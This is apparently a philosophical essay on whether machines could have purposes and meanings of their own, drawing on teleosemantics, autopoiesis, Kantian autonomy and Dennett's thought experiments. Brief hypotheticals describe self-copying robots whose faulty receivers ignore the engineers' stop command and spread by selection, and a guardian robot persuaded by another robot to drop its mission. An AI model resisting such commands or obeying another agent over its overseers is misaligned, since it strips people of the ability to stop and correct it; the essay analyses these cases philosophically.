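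Millikan's short definition is a version of the weak theory. But in *Biofunctions*, Millikan (2021) warns that copying and its effects alone would fit every stage of any cycle. Rain fills the lakes, and the lakes evaporate into new clouds, so the rain from earlier clouds helps to explain later clouds, yet clouds are not for raining. She therefore adds that the line must have survived because of a correlation between the feature and its effect, which requires contrasting cases where the feature was missing. This places her with the strong theory. Buller prefers the weak theory, and excludes clouds by requiring inheritance and a contribution to an organism's fitness. He notes that biologists have found little variation in many physiological and biochemical traits. It would be odd if a process essential for making sperm or eggs had no function merely because no mutation had produced an alternative.

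Buller's argument is persuasive about living things, but for machines there is a reason to require that a part was selected over rivals. If engineers design a robot with a working detector and it makes exact copies of itself, the detector's past performance and the engineers' plan both explain the later copies, and both give the detector the same function. Replication alone supplies ancestors and inherited parts, and if a part helped to produce the copies, the weak theory gives it a function. Selection also explains why the robots have this part and not another. If the part began as a copying error, as the gripping arm did, selection can give it a function that no designer intended, which exact copying cannot do.

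Selection alone does not give a part a function. Some fruit flies carry a gene, the segregation distorter, that disables sperm that lack it, so 95 to 99% of a male's working sperm carry the gene. Males with two copies are sterile or die young. The gene spreads because it disables sperm, but biologists do not call disabling sperm its function. Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore proposed that, to have a function, a part must also benefit the larger system that contains it, and Buller includes this requirement in both theories. Robot code that spread by erasing other code, and harmed the robots by doing so, would have no function under this rule.

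The robot example also makes selection look simpler than it usually is. Christie, Brusse and colleagues object that philosophers developed this approach, the selected effects theory, with a simple and intuitive picture of natural selection. In her reply, *Rescuing Proper Functions*, Millikan (2022) finds their paper most interesting on cases where selection changes the environment and so changes the pressures that caused the selection. This could easily happen with the robots. Once 86% of them are heading for the same lamps, there may be queues at the chargers, and robots that search in the dark may do better. The effect that made the detector common would then not be what keeps it common, and a theory of function has to specify which of the two periods determines the detector's function.

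### When people do the selecting

Ordinary tools satisfy Millikan's definition. Manufacturers copy last year's screwdriver because it drove screws, and they copy fuel gauges, which are signals, because earlier ones worked. So a history of copying and success cannot be enough to make a signal's meaning the machine's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard restriction that the selection must be non-intentional if it is to explain original intentionality, because a theory that appealed to the selectors' purposes would rely on intentionality to explain intentionality.

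In Dennett's example of plainly intentional selection, a soft-drink machine built in the United States goes into a certain internal state when it detects a quarter. Its owners ship it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight, size and metal as the American coin. If the local Pepsi franchise chose the machine because it could detect quarter-balboas, its response to the first Panamanian coin is a correct detection. If the machine arrived by mistake, that first response means nothing. The circuitry is the same in both cases, so what the response means depends on what people wanted the machine for. Dennett thinks human thoughts are no different in principle. Anyone who disagrees has to find a kind of selection that does not depend on what anybody wants.

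The Moon robots could evolve under either kind of selection. Engineers might inspect them after each cycle and order more copies of those that had reached a charger. With the right quotas, the robots carrying the detector would again reach 86%. The engineers' purpose would then explain why the detector spread, as a farmer's purpose explains why dairy cows give so much milk. But if flat batteries alone had stopped the other robots from copying themselves, nobody's purpose would explain its spread.

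Whether a function is natural depends on whether anyone intended the effect, not on whether people were involved. Farmers weeding their wheat fields pulled up the rye plants that looked least like wheat, and over many generations rye came to resemble wheat. The farmers were deliberately removing rye, but the resemblance has the function of hiding rye from weeders, which none of them wanted. If engineers tried to remove a line of robots and left only the ones that were good at hiding, the survivors' skill would also be a natural function.

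Even deliberate breeding may leave an animal with some meaning of its own. Shepherds breed dogs to herd sheep, but they know nothing about the signals in a dog's brain that track a straying ewe. They choose the dogs that herd well, and the signals are passed on because they helped. Such a signal is about the ewe because of the part it played in herding, and no shepherd gave it that meaning. The ban on intentional selection stops a theory from using such selection to explain all aboutness, but it doesn't follow that whatever people breed has only borrowed meaning. People seem to confer the functions they select for, but they may confer nothing on the hidden parts that perform them.

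Training a neural network raises the same issue. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) calls training a form of artificial selection, in which the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, change under pressure to reduce errors. It also notes that evolution's mutations are random, whereas a training program adjusts the weights in whatever direction lowers the error. The effect selected for depends on the stage of training. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), pre-training rewards probable continuations of a text, so a false but probable sentence counts as a success. Fine-tuning does tend to select against answers because they are false or incoherent. When human raters judge the answers, the stage that ties the model's outputs to truth is therefore also the one that relies most directly on people's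 grasp of meaning.

Training also produces no offspring. It changes one set of weights many times. Justin Garson has argued that selection can work without copying, by keeping some items and losing others. If so, a brain could acquire new functions by keeping some connections between its cells and losing others. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes Nicholas Shea's theory as also holding that the functions behind representation do not depend solely on biological evolution. If either is right, reproduction is one way to acquire functions, but a machine might acquire them without it.

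### When the design and the history disagree

Suppose the engineers installed the light detector only to record how bright the lunar surface was. Later, a copying error connects it to the wheels, and robots with the new connection reach the lit chargers more often and leave more copies. The detector now has the assigned function of measuring brightness and the selected function of finding chargers. If it measures the brightness of a sunlit rock correctly but steers the robot toward it, it performs its assigned function and fails at its selected one.

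Millikan's theory does not require choosing a single meaning for the signal, since she holds that a biological part never has just one function. The signal's meaning depends on its user. For engineers who read the robot's log to measure brightness, it means brightness. The steering system uses the same signal to reach chargers. If the engineers stopped reading the log, nothing would use the signal to measure brightness, but it would still steer the wheels.

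A sharper conflict arises if each robot has a receiver that stops it from copying itself when the engineers send a command. Robots with a faulty receiver ignore the command and leave more copies, so the fault spreads until almost every receiver is defective by the engineers' standard. But on the strong theory the fault has acquired a function, because robots with it out-copied the others by continuing to copy. Biologists make a similar claim, in a case with no designer, when they say that a penguin's flippers are no longer for flying. Paul Griffiths and Godfrey-Smith hold that recent selection determines a part's function, and *Functions and Populations* includes this in its statement of the traditional theory. Recent selection can replace an older selected function but cannot change what the engineers wanted, so the receiver works properly as part of the robot but is still defective as the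 engineers' tool.

### What the frog's signal is about

A frog flicks out its tongue at any small dark thing that moves past it, including a lead pellet rolled by an experimenter. The frog is wrong about the pellet if the signal in its brain means "food", but right if the signal means "small dark moving thing". Frogs with this signal did well because small dark moving things were usually flies, so their history seems to fit both readings. Jerry Fodor concluded that functions are too indeterminate to fix what a state is about.

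The usual reply, that only properties that made a difference count, does not settle the matter. It works for hearts, which spread because they pumped blood and not because they made a noise. But the fly's look and its food value both made a difference, because the frog got the food by reacting to the look. Karen Neander describes the same problem for an antelope gene that changes the shape of haemoglobin. The change raises oxygen uptake, so the antelope can graze on higher ground and eat better. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects.

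Millikan holds that the frog's signal means "food", because only food made the tongue-flick worthwhile for the system that uses the signal. Neander holds that it means "something small, dark and moving", because the frog's eyes react to size, shade and movement, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity to nutrition that the eyes never had. Paul Pietroski supports Neander's view with a story about the kimu, colour-blind creatures in which a mutation produces a state that responds to red. The kimu enjoy red, so they climb a hill each morning to see it, and by luck they avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory the state means something like "fewer snorf this way", even though a kimu might not recognise a snorf standing in front of it. Millikan accepts that result, but it is hard to believe, and it counts against the view that only the benefit to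 a signal's user determines what the signal means.

The same choice arises for the Moon robots. On Millikan's account, the signal means there is a charger ahead, so a robot that heads for a sunlit rock has made a mistake. On Neander's, it means there is a bright light ahead, so the signal was correct. *How Frogs See the World* proposes settling such disputes by asking which content fits the best scientific explanations of the animal's behaviour. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, argues that no existing account solves the problem and offers a new one. Papineau thinks the content may really be indeterminate in creatures without separate beliefs and desires.

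Animals raise the same difficulty. When a newly built robot's signal is ambiguous, people can ask the engineers what they meant by it, and the answer settles the signal's assigned function. There is no one to ask about a frog or a remote descendant of the robots. If an unclear signal doesn't rule out a frog's having states of its own about the world, it doesn't rule out a robot's having them either.

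### Functions without ancestors

Under Millikan's definition, a thing without ancestors can still get a function from the device that produced it, if that device normally performs its own function by producing such things. Millikan calls such a function "derived". For example, a chameleon may produce a pattern of colours that no chameleon has shown before. The pattern still has the function of hiding the animal, because the mechanism that produced it has the function of matching the skin to the surroundings and hides the chameleon by making such patterns.

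She treats artefacts the same way. Evolution and learning give functions to the brain mechanisms that form human purposes, and these mechanisms can carry out a purpose by making a tool. The light detector in the first robot to have one is therefore for finding chargers, even though no earlier detector ever found one. It would have that function even if it never worked. Similarly, a can opener built on a completely new principle is still a can opener even if it fails to open any cans.

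Something can have a derived function without having derived intentionality. In *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, Roloff argues that every selected effects theory needs derived functions, partly to explain thoughts with new contents. If a woman is the first person ever to wonder whether octopuses would enjoy chess, her thought has no ancestors, and its function derives from the mechanisms in her brain that produced it. Yet nobody would say that her thought is about octopuses only because of someone else. The robot's detector is different because the mechanisms behind it are in other people's heads.

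When a robot builds a duplicate of itself, the duplicate's detector gets a derived function from the parent's copying machinery. That machinery got its own function from the engineers, so the detector's function traces back to them, however many generations there are. But if the parent could copy itself only because its detector had found a charger, the duplicate's detector also has a function from its ancestry, at least on the weak theory. Both explanations are correct, and in an exact copy the detector has the same function on both.

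### The first machine and a late descendant

On these theories, the standard argument from derived meaning fits a first-generation robot quite well. Its detector is for finding chargers because engineers wanted it to find them, and its signals can be false because they can fall short of what the engineers wanted. The robot has no purposes beyond those the engineers gave it, unless it has learned since leaving the workshop and learning counts as a source of natural functions. Its ability to copy itself gives it no further purposes before it has made any copies.

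A robot ten thousand generations later might have a detector that arose from a copying error and spread because robots with it found chargers while their rivals ran out of power. No one would have designed the detector or chosen the robots that had it. Its signal would be about chargers, or about bright lights if Neander is right, in the same sense that a frog's signal is about food or small dark things. Engineers made the robot's lineage possible, but conditions on the early Earth did the same for the frog's, so a teleosemanticist who grants original intentionality to the frog has no good reason to deny it to the robot because its ancestors came from a workshop.

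That is still much less than intending to build a child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes sophisticated concepts as the most serious problem for these theories, since it is hard to see how selection could have favoured thoughts about democracy or quarks. A robot's plan for its offspring would raise the same problem, so selection for finding chargers does not by itself make the robot the author of its offspring.

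The robot's parts may also differ in where their functions come from. Its drill may have kept its original design and also been retained in every generation because it supplied metal for copies. In that case, the engineers' purpose and the lineage's history both make it a drill. Its radio may still transmit ore counts to an office on Earth that closed centuries ago. If the radio never helped a robot make a copy, its only function is the one the engineers gave it.

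## Theories of autonomy: self-maintenance and self-given rules

Theories of selected function trace a machine's purposes to its ancestors. Other philosophers and biologists look at what a thing does for itself while it exists. Shirt-Ediss (2016), in *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells*, finds the same split among scientists who study the origin of life. The larger camp thinks of life as reproduction and evolution across generations, while the smaller camp thinks of it as the way a single cell keeps itself going. If purposes come from self-maintenance, a machine could have purposes of its own without ever copying itself, and even many generations of copying might not produce any.

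### Kant's tree and Kant's watch

The idea goes back to Kant's *Critique of Judgment* (1790). In section 64, Kant gives three reasons for calling a tree "both cause and effect of itself". A tree produces other trees of its kind. Unlike a snowdrift, it grows by converting what it absorbs into its own sort of material. And its parts keep one another alive. The tree produces its leaves, but repeatedly stripping them will kill it.

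In section 65 of the *Critique of Judgment*, Kant contrasts organisms with a watch. Each of the watch's wheels is there to move the others, but no wheel makes another. He adds that a watch does not make other watches, replace its missing parts or repair itself. He concludes that a machine has only the power to move, while an organism has the power to form things, itself included.

But reproduction, growth and repair can occur separately. Paley's imagined watch could make other watches with its lathes and files, but it could not mend its own spring. An adult housefly no longer grows, but its cells still replace worn-out proteins. Kant's definition of an organism requires only that the parts be causes and effects of each other's form, so a tree that never produced seeds would satisfy it, while Paley's watch would not.

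Kant also requires that an organism's form not come from the ideas of a rational being outside it. That excludes everything people design, however well it repairs itself. He thinks we can only investigate trees as if they had purposes, by a distant analogy with ourselves. Many modern theorists drop this reservation, but they disagree about whether a designed thing could qualify.

### How a cell makes itself

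Two Chilean biologists, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, took up the idea of self-production in the 1970s under the name autopoiesis. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, illustrates it with a free-living cell, which depends on three processes:

| Process | What it provides | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Metabolism | New proteins, nucleic acids and fats | Nutrients and working enzymes |
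| Folding and assembly | Working enzymes, transporter proteins and the membrane | New proteins and fats, and the right internal chemistry |
| Transport across the membrane | The right internal chemistry and a supply of nutrients | The membrane and transporter proteins |

In a living cell, each process needs something that another provides. The philosophers of biology Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio call this pattern organisational closure and analyse it in terms of constraints. A constraint channels a process and survives it unchanged, as a pipe channels water. Enzymes constrain chemical reactions, and a membrane constrains what flows in and out. A set of constraints is closed if each one depends on at least one other in the set and helps to produce at least one other. A cell with closure still takes in food and energy from outside. A candle flame does not have closure, because its heat melts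 the wax that feeds it but does not make the wick.

Closure is supposed to explain how things can be good or bad for the cell itself. A stopped watch still exists, and only its owner is worse off. If a cell's transporter proteins stop working, its internal chemistry drifts, new proteins fold badly, and the cell soon ceases to exist. Working transporters are therefore good for the cell. Their function is to help maintain the system that makes them, regardless of what its ancestors did or what anyone wants.

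Maturana and Varela, who founded the theory, say in *Autopoiesis and Cognition* that any attempt to characterise living systems by purpose or function is "doomed to fail". Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, explains how later writers brought purposes back into the theory. Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out that a system could in theory produce itself yet do nothing when conditions became harmful. He therefore added adaptivity, a system's ability to adjust its behaviour to avoid breaking down. A bacterium that swims towards glucose has this ability.

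Di Paolo and two colleagues count something as an agent if it is a distinct individual, is the source of its own activity, and acts by standards that come from its own organisation. People with Parkinson's disease are distinct individuals and the source of their tremors, but they are not the agents of those movements because the tremors serve no goal of theirs.

### Jaeger's argument about algorithms

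Jaeger uses the same ideas to argue that no present AI system is an agent. An organism's first goal is to stay in existence, and "nobody told it to do so". An algorithm has no such goal. People supply its instructions, its data, the measure of its success and the computer it runs on, so it acts only on someone's behalf, if at all. He argues that this is also true of language models, because people chose their task of completing text, even though that task is very general.

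Jaeger thinks more computing power would not give a machine agency, because agency depends on how a system is organised. He grants that programmers can simulate self-production, but the simulation does not produce the hardware that runs it. Putting the program into a robot doesn't change this, since the program and the body remain separate.

AI agents have since acquired memories, tools and ways of adjusting to results. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, call these features engineered approximations of closure. The agents' feedback loops do not rebuild the computers, power supplies and training procedures that make the loops possible. Vieira and Gabora (2026), in *Autocatalytic Constraint Closure as an Organizational Principle for Machine Consciousness*, find that AI systems do have a limited kind of self-sustaining organisation while they work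 on a task, but that it does not persist from one context to another. Even if it did, the systems would still depend on others to make their hardware.

All this supports Jaeger's claim that present algorithms do not manufacture themselves. To conclude that their goals come from outside, one must also assume that self-manufacture is the only possible source of a system's own goals. Anyone who accepts selected functions will reject that assumption, since selection could give a robot's detector a purpose that nobody assigned, even if the robot could not replace any of its own parts.

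### A robot that keeps itself going

Suppose one of the Moon robots drives to a sunny ridge whenever its battery runs low. It finds its own energy, but it doesn't make itself. If it fails to reach the ridge, it stops, and a technician could switch it on again fifty years later, whereas most cells could not restart after stopping for that long.

If the robot also contained a workshop that smelted ore and made a replacement for every part that wore out, including the solar panels, the memory chips and the workshop's own tools, its parts would depend on one another. The panels would power the tools, the tools would make the panels, and the chips would hold the program that directs the work. If any of these failed for long, the others would wear out and the robot would stop working. No existing robot comes close to this, though some can repair or add to their own bodies. A robot with such a workshop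 would have closure, and it would also be adaptive if it saved power in the dark and moved away from rockfalls.

Jaeger could reply that the robot's program is still separate from its hardware. He argues that the two are inseparable in a cell, because genes carry the instructions for the molecules that read the genes. But the robot's program also directs the making of the chips that run it. An engineer could copy the program into another robot, but biologists have moved a whole genome from one species of bacterium into another, and nobody concludes from this that bacteria have no goals. Jaeger adds that proteins fold by physics, without instructions from the genes, but molten metal likewise cools without instructions from the robot's program.

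The other objection is that engineers designed the robot to maintain itself. Rubin and colleagues say that designers inevitably build outside constraints and their own choices of value into artificial systems. Kant's condition would exclude the robot for a similar reason, but it would also exclude a Paley organism, the designed double of a wild bacterium. If both bacteria starve, it is hard to see why that would be bad for only one of them. The robot has needs because of its engineers, but it would keep those needs even if the engineers changed their minds.

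Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, agrees with Jaeger that present machines pursue only goals that people assign, but he thinks machines that gathered energy and produced their own replacements could become agents even with very little intelligence. This prospect alarms him, and he wants engineering standards to prohibit machines from harvesting energy directly from their surroundings. Tomczyk suggests that an artificial autonomous system, if anyone ever creates one, would function just like an organism without being biologically alive. Jaeger's argument therefore gives good reason to deny that programs running on other people's computers have goals of their own, but no good reason to deny that a machine that produced itself would have them.

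### Mules and worker bees

Hossaini's definition of an autonomous agent, which he adapts from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, includes the ability to reproduce. The robot with the workshop makes no other robots, so it would fail this definition, as would nearly every mule. Yet a mule looks for water, refuses a dangerous path and kicks a dog that bothers it, and none of this depends on whether it could have a foal. Hossaini's own examples of biological agency include bees, which solve counting tasks by scanning the targets in a particular flight pattern, but foraging bees are workers, and very few workers leave offspring.

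A mule's skin and gut would soon fail if its cells stopped dividing, but this reproduction of cells is a means of maintaining the mule. An individual has to exist before it can reproduce, and in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, Maturana and Varela discuss reproduction under the heading "a Complication of the Unity".

A mule has parents, so these cases leave open whether an agent needs ancestors. The definition of closure does not require them. Jaeger says that organisms must pass on their organisation to evolve, and that an organism's present organisation depends on earlier states of itself and its ancestors. Both claims are true of known organisms, but neither shows that a self-maintaining thing without ancestors would have no goals.

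Worker bees are also a problem for the self-maintenance view. A honeybee that stings a bear usually dies. If her actions are judged by whether they help her persist, stinging is a failure, yet bees seem to do it well. Jaeger explains most such cases as organisms sacrificing themselves for relatives. That explanation relies on selection over generations, so it brings reproduction back into the account. One could instead say that the colony maintains itself, but then it is less clear that the bee is an agent in her own right.

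### From needs to aboutness

Even if the robot has needs of its own, its states might not be about anything. A geranium needs water, but it doesn't have to represent where the water is. Jaeger accepts this gap between having needs and representing things. He says that natural agency requires no cognition or intention, and that an organism's internal "models" of its surroundings need not be representations. Di Paolo is an enactivist, and according to Tomczyk, enactivists explain perception without internal symbolic representations.

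An organism's needs provide a standard for whether its behaviour succeeds, but aboutness requires a standard of truth or accuracy. Some bacteria swim towards chemicals that resemble food but cannot feed them. The swimming does them no good, but that alone does not show that they have misrepresented anything. A false belief can also lead to success, as it did for the thirsty monkey that found water because of one.

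Papineau's account of signals suggests a way to close part of the gap. On that account, a signal represents the condition under which the behaviour it causes will achieve its end. Teleosemantic theories usually derive that end from the system's history, but a self-maintaining system's present organisation might supply it instead. Suppose a signal makes the robot turn its solar panels east, and the robot needs the electricity to keep making its parts. The signal then means that the sun is in the east, and it could be false even on the robot's first morning of operation. This requires no ancestors, but it does require more than self-maintenance, because the system must also use signals to guide what it does.

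Self-maintenance gives a signal only a modest kind of aboutness. The signal might mean "sun" or only "bright light", the same problem as with the frog, and it is hard to see how thoughts about the Trojan War help maintain a body. Even agency requires more than self-regulation, according to *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024). A single-celled organism regulates itself, but its reaction to light seems to depend on its species rather than on anything it has learned. Their model requires an agent's actions and goals to reflect its own history, but doesn't require the agent to be alive or conscious.

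### Binding oneself to rules

Kant had another idea of autonomy, which does not require a body that repairs itself. A falling stone cannot break the law of gravity, but someone who judges that an object is a charger takes on commitments she can fail to honour. For example, she must expect it to supply power and to still be there when she looks away. On the Kantian view, her thought has its content because she binds herself to rules like these.

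The computer scientist Richard Evans has tried to build a machine on Kantian lines. In *The Apperception Engine* (2022), he reads the *Critique of Pure Reason* as an account of what any physical system must do to have experience. By experience he means representing a world of lasting objects whose attributes change according to laws, whether or not the representation is accurate. He thinks a system must achieve aboutness by making sense of the sensory data it receives, and that receiving the data, or even predicting the next reading, is not enough.

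His program, also called the Apperception Engine, takes a sequence of unlabelled sensor readings and searches for a set of explicit rules that explains the sequence and satisfies conditions of unity that Evans takes from Kant. Suppose a sensor reports light, dark, light, dark. A simple predictor could learn that light and dark alternate. The kind of theory Evans wants might instead posit a lamp that switches between two states and still exists while it is dark.

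Evans addresses original intentionality directly in another 2022 paper, *Self-Legislating Machines*. He asks how a machine's states could have content at all, how that content could concern particular things in the world, and how the machine could defer to the world when the content doesn't match it. He answers the first question with the idea of one thing counting as another. Pushing a piece of wood counts as moving a bishop because of the rules of chess. Similarly, an event inside a machine could count as a thought because of rules, provided the machine makes its own rules by reprogramming itself.

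To explain how self-given rules connect with the world, Evans uses the idea of recollection from the philosopher Robert Brandom's reading of Hegel. Recollection means making sense of one's earlier judgements in the light of later ones. Suppose a Moon robot has a rule that bright lights are chargers, so it drives to a sunlit rock. It could simply adopt a new rule. But if it also treats the trip as a mistake about chargers, it no longer treats its own rules as the final authority on what a charger is.

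### Whether a designed machine could make its own rules

Jaeger could say that the engine's goals still come from outside, because Evans wrote its search procedure and its conditions of unity. But on Kant's view, people do not choose the basic concepts, such as cause and substance, with which they make sense of the world. They use those concepts to form more specific rules, and the engine also forms rules that Evans did not write. If a given starting point ruled out self-legislation, people could not legislate for themselves either.

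A harder problem is how anything can bind itself. A machine that adopts a rule without following any earlier standard chooses arbitrarily, but if it does follow one, at least one of its rules is not self-made. A machine also hardly seems bound by a rule it can drop as soon as the rule becomes inconvenient. Recollection helps a little, because the machine has to count some of its past judgements as mistakes, but this doesn't explain why mistakes should matter to it. Needs could help here, because a robot that will fall apart unless it finds power has a reason to identify chargers correctly, and it did not have to give itself that reason.

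Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil hold that governing oneself by self-made rules requires some form of consciousness. If they are right, a program could meet all of Evans's conditions and still fail the Kantian requirement. Otherwise, a designed machine could in principle meet it in its first generation. Copying might even make this harder, because a robot that receives its parent's finished theory of the world starts with rules it did not make. Those rules become its own only when it can test and revise them.

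### Hanna against Kantbots

Hanna (2025) argues in *On the Impossibility of Kantbots* that no machine could ever do what Kant did. A "Kantbot" would be a conscious, intelligent digital system whose achievements equalled or exceeded Kant's. Hanna calls the idea "nonsense on stilts" and gives ten reasons against it.

Hanna's first two reasons are that only animals can be conscious or have human intelligence, and a Kantbot is not an animal. They rest on the view that a mind is the form of a whole living animal and is not located in any part of it, as a university is not located in any one of its buildings. Hanna points out that we already know how to produce conscious, intelligent beings, through ordinary human reproduction and development, but this does not rule out other ways. If life is what matters, he also needs a reason to exclude a robot that produces itself as a cell does.

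Hanna bases another reason on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that in any consistent formal system of a certain strength, some true statements cannot be proved within the system. Hanna says that Kant could go beyond this limit and computers cannot. To do so for a given system, Kant would have had to know that the system was consistent, and Hanna gives no evidence that anyone can know this about every such system. Hanna also argues that Kant could pretend to be a machine, while a machine cannot, because nothing can pretend to be what it already is. But by the same reasoning Kant could not pretend to be a human being, and that inability was not a defect in his mind.

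Hanna's tenth reason, the most relevant to Evans, is that every computer relies on a background of meanings and social practices that it did not supply, whereas rational animals supply one for themselves and their computers. This is true of the Apperception Engine, whose inputs count as sensor readings because people set it up that way. But no single person supplies the whole background either. Kant, for example, learned German from other people. If the background comes from a community, machines might develop one by correcting each other's use of signals and teaching newcomers. They would need newcomers because robots wear out, but these could come from a factory instead of from parents.

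## Thought experiments about robots, genes and creatures without a past

An evolved robot would differ from a factory-made one in its history and probably in its parts, so it would be hard to tell which difference mattered to its mind. Philosophers use imaginary cases to separate the two. In some, a thing's insides stay the same while its past or surroundings change. In others, a machine does everything a person does, and philosophers ask what it still lacks.

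### The coin detector in Panama

Dennett imagines a soft-drink machine, later sent to Panama, whose coin detector enters a state he calls Q when it receives an American quarter. One kind of slug, a worthless disc, also produces Q. Nothing in the wiring makes the quarter the right cause of Q and the slug a wrong one. The device is a quarter detector, rather than a quarter-or-slug detector, only because its designers, owners and users want it to detect quarters.

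The machine's new owners in Panama want it to detect quarter-balboas, which American mints struck from the same stock as quarters between 1966 and 1984. After the move, an American quarter counts as a slug. It still puts the device into the same physical state, but that state is now a mistake instead of a correct detection. Dennett also gives the device a crude memory, a counter that reads 1,435,792 when it leaves the United States. He thinks the counter makes no difference, even if the new owners forgot to reset it, because what matters is still what they chose the machine for.

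When Dennett first proposed discussing a vending machine's coin detector, Fodor told him that the case was irrelevant, because Searle was right about artefacts like that. The two sides therefore agree about vending machines but disagree about people. Suppose someone secretly moves Jones, who knows horses well, to a planet that instead has "schmorses", which only a trained biologist could tell from horses. When he sees one, he might falsely believe that it is a horse, or truly believe that it is a schmorse. Philosophers who believe in original intentionality think there is a fact about which belief he has, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks that Jones is a more sophisticated coin detector, and that if two interpretations fit him equally well, there is nothing further to discover.

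### The robot that guards its owner

Dennett's other case is a machine far more capable than a coin detector. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way to get there is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need protection and a supply of energy. A fixed installation could not move if somebody decided to put a motorway through it, so you build a giant robot, with the capsule inside, that can look for energy and avoid danger.

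You will be unconscious, so the robot will have to make its own plans. If other people have had the same idea, it will have to compete with their robots for fuel and water, and work out when an alliance would help. It will set itself secondary goals, some of which may take a century. It will also need to monitor its own states, and will be able to report what it takes them to mean. Despite your best efforts, it may do things that harm you. Another robot might persuade it to give up its mission for a different one.

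According to the standard argument from derived meaning, none of this is real planning or deciding, because the robot exists only to serve its owner. Dennett replies that the same reasoning applies to people:

1. Engineers built the robot to preserve its owner, so its states have only derived meaning, however well it plans.
2. Natural selection built human beings to preserve their genes. In the biologist Richard Dawkins's phrase, we are "survival machines".
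3. So human thoughts have only derived meaning too.

People, like the robot, can ignore the purpose for which they exist, as monks do when they have no children. In Dennett's view, this does not make their thoughts original, any more than disobedience makes the robot's thoughts original.

One objection is that genes have no thoughts from which ours could derive. Dennett agrees that genes are stupid and that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but he thinks this is an advantage. If every meaning came from an earlier meaning, the series would go back forever, so it has to start with something that represents nothing.

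But if natural selection has no thoughts or purposes to confer, as Dennett concedes, then human intentionality is original by the usual definition, as his opponents claim. Dennett can answer that this gains them little. They wanted original intentionality to guarantee that each thought has one definite meaning and that the thinker has special access to it, and descent from a mindless process guarantees neither. The only remaining difference between humans and the robot is that the robot's designers had minds, which themselves came from the same mindless process. It is hard to see why this extra step should make the robot's planning a mere imitation.

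The argument also works in reverse. Someone who is certain that human thoughts are not derived can conclude that step 1 is false, and that building a thing for a purpose does not make all its meaning derivative. The robot's meaning would then not be derivative merely because engineers built it. Either way, the fact that machines have makers does not show that people have "genuine" intentionality and machines lack it. Searle can still distinguish people from machines by their physical powers, but that distinction does not depend on whether they have makers.

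The robot in this story has no offspring, and on Dennett's view having offspring would not change its status. If its descendants evolved for a thousand generations, their meaning would still be derived, but its source would gradually shift from the engineers to natural selection.

### Learning instead of ancestry

Dretske replied to Dennett in a letter that people could "create an artifact that acquired original intentionality", but not one that had it when it was created. In his view, whatever the engineers provide in advance is only an assigned function, however well they foresee the robot's surroundings. Once the robot starts to learn, its own experience can give its states natural functions.

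Suppose a new Moon robot has a light detector that does not yet control its wheels. The robot wanders, and whenever it reaches a charger while the detector is active, its learning program strengthens the connection between the detector and the wheels. After a few weeks it drives towards lights. The detector now steers the robot because its signal had coincided with reaching chargers, and no engineer chose that connection. On Dretske's account, the signal now means that a charger is ahead.

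Dretske held that a state can misrepresent only once learning is over, since until then its meaning is still forming. Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between learning and what comes after, and he doubted that there is one. Suppose the robot meets its first sunlit rock in the sixth week. If learning ended in the fifth, the robot makes a mistake about the rock. If learning is still going on, the rock is one more training example, and the signal may then mean "charger or sunlit rock", in which case the robot makes no mistake.

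The problem is that the signal's meaning depends on where the line falls. Vagueness alone would not be serious, since nobody can name the day a child learned to talk. Dretske's defenders could avoid the problem by looking at what strengthened the connection. The rock supplied no power, so reaching it did nothing to strengthen the connection, whichever week it was. This removes the need for a whistle, but it would still be unclear, as with the frog, whether the signal means "charger" or only "bright light".

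Dennett accepts Fodor's objection and adds the case of the cuckoo. A newly hatched cuckoo tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to. Dretske was willing to say that no beliefs are innate, which would mean the chick has none about eggs. Dennett replies that if trial and error within one life can give a state its meaning, trial and error over many generations should too.

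If Dretske is right, a robot could acquire original intentionality within weeks of leaving the factory, without ever reproducing. If Dennett's reply is also right, selection among self-copying robots could produce original intentionality too, but more slowly.

### What natural selection explains

Nanay objects to Dennett's comparison between natural selection and a designer. Human intentionality can derive from natural selection only if selection helps to explain it, and philosophers of biology disagree about whether selection explains why any individual has the traits it has.

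Elliott Sober argues that selection only eliminates. Nanay illustrates this with a family of organisms, but the example also works with robots. A robot makes two copies of itself, and a copying error gives one of them a better gripping arm. The copy without the better arm cannot collect enough ore and stops working. The other makes a robot that also has the better arm. According to Sober, this last robot has the arm because of the copying error and because its parent passed the arm on, and the failure of its "uncle" has nothing to do with it.

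Karen Neander replies that selection helps to explain an individual's traits if it is cumulative. A complicated arm needs many lucky errors, each building on the last. Selection makes early improvements common, so there are many more robots in which the next improvement can occur. Nanay thinks Sober's argument fails where resources are limited, because the ore that the uncle didn't collect is there for its relatives. He therefore objects only that Dennett relies on one side of an open dispute.

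This dispute affects some theories of function more than others. On Buller's weak theory, the arm has a function because it helped the parent to collect ore and so to make this robot. Sober can accept that. The strong theory also requires rivals that did worse, and Sober thinks those rivals are irrelevant to the individual. Defenders of the strong theory can reply that selection explains why the arm is common in the population, which is enough to give it a function.

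Nanay's other objection would stand even if Neander were right. If someone designed a corkscrew to open wine bottles, that is sufficient to explain why opening bottles is its function. For mass-produced corkscrews there is one more step, since the manufacturer designed a type and each corkscrew belongs to it. Natural selection needs the same step. It favoured ancestral hearts because they pumped blood, so pumping is the function of a baby's heart if hers is of the same type as theirs. Nanay considers three ways to say what makes them the same type:

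- They share a function. This is circular, because the type was supposed to explain the function.
- They share a shape. But a fish's heart has one upper chamber and a frog's has two, and a malformed heart is still a heart.
- They come from copies of the same genes. But the genes for an eagle's wing are copies of the genes for an ancient amphibian's foreleg, and a wing is not a foreleg.

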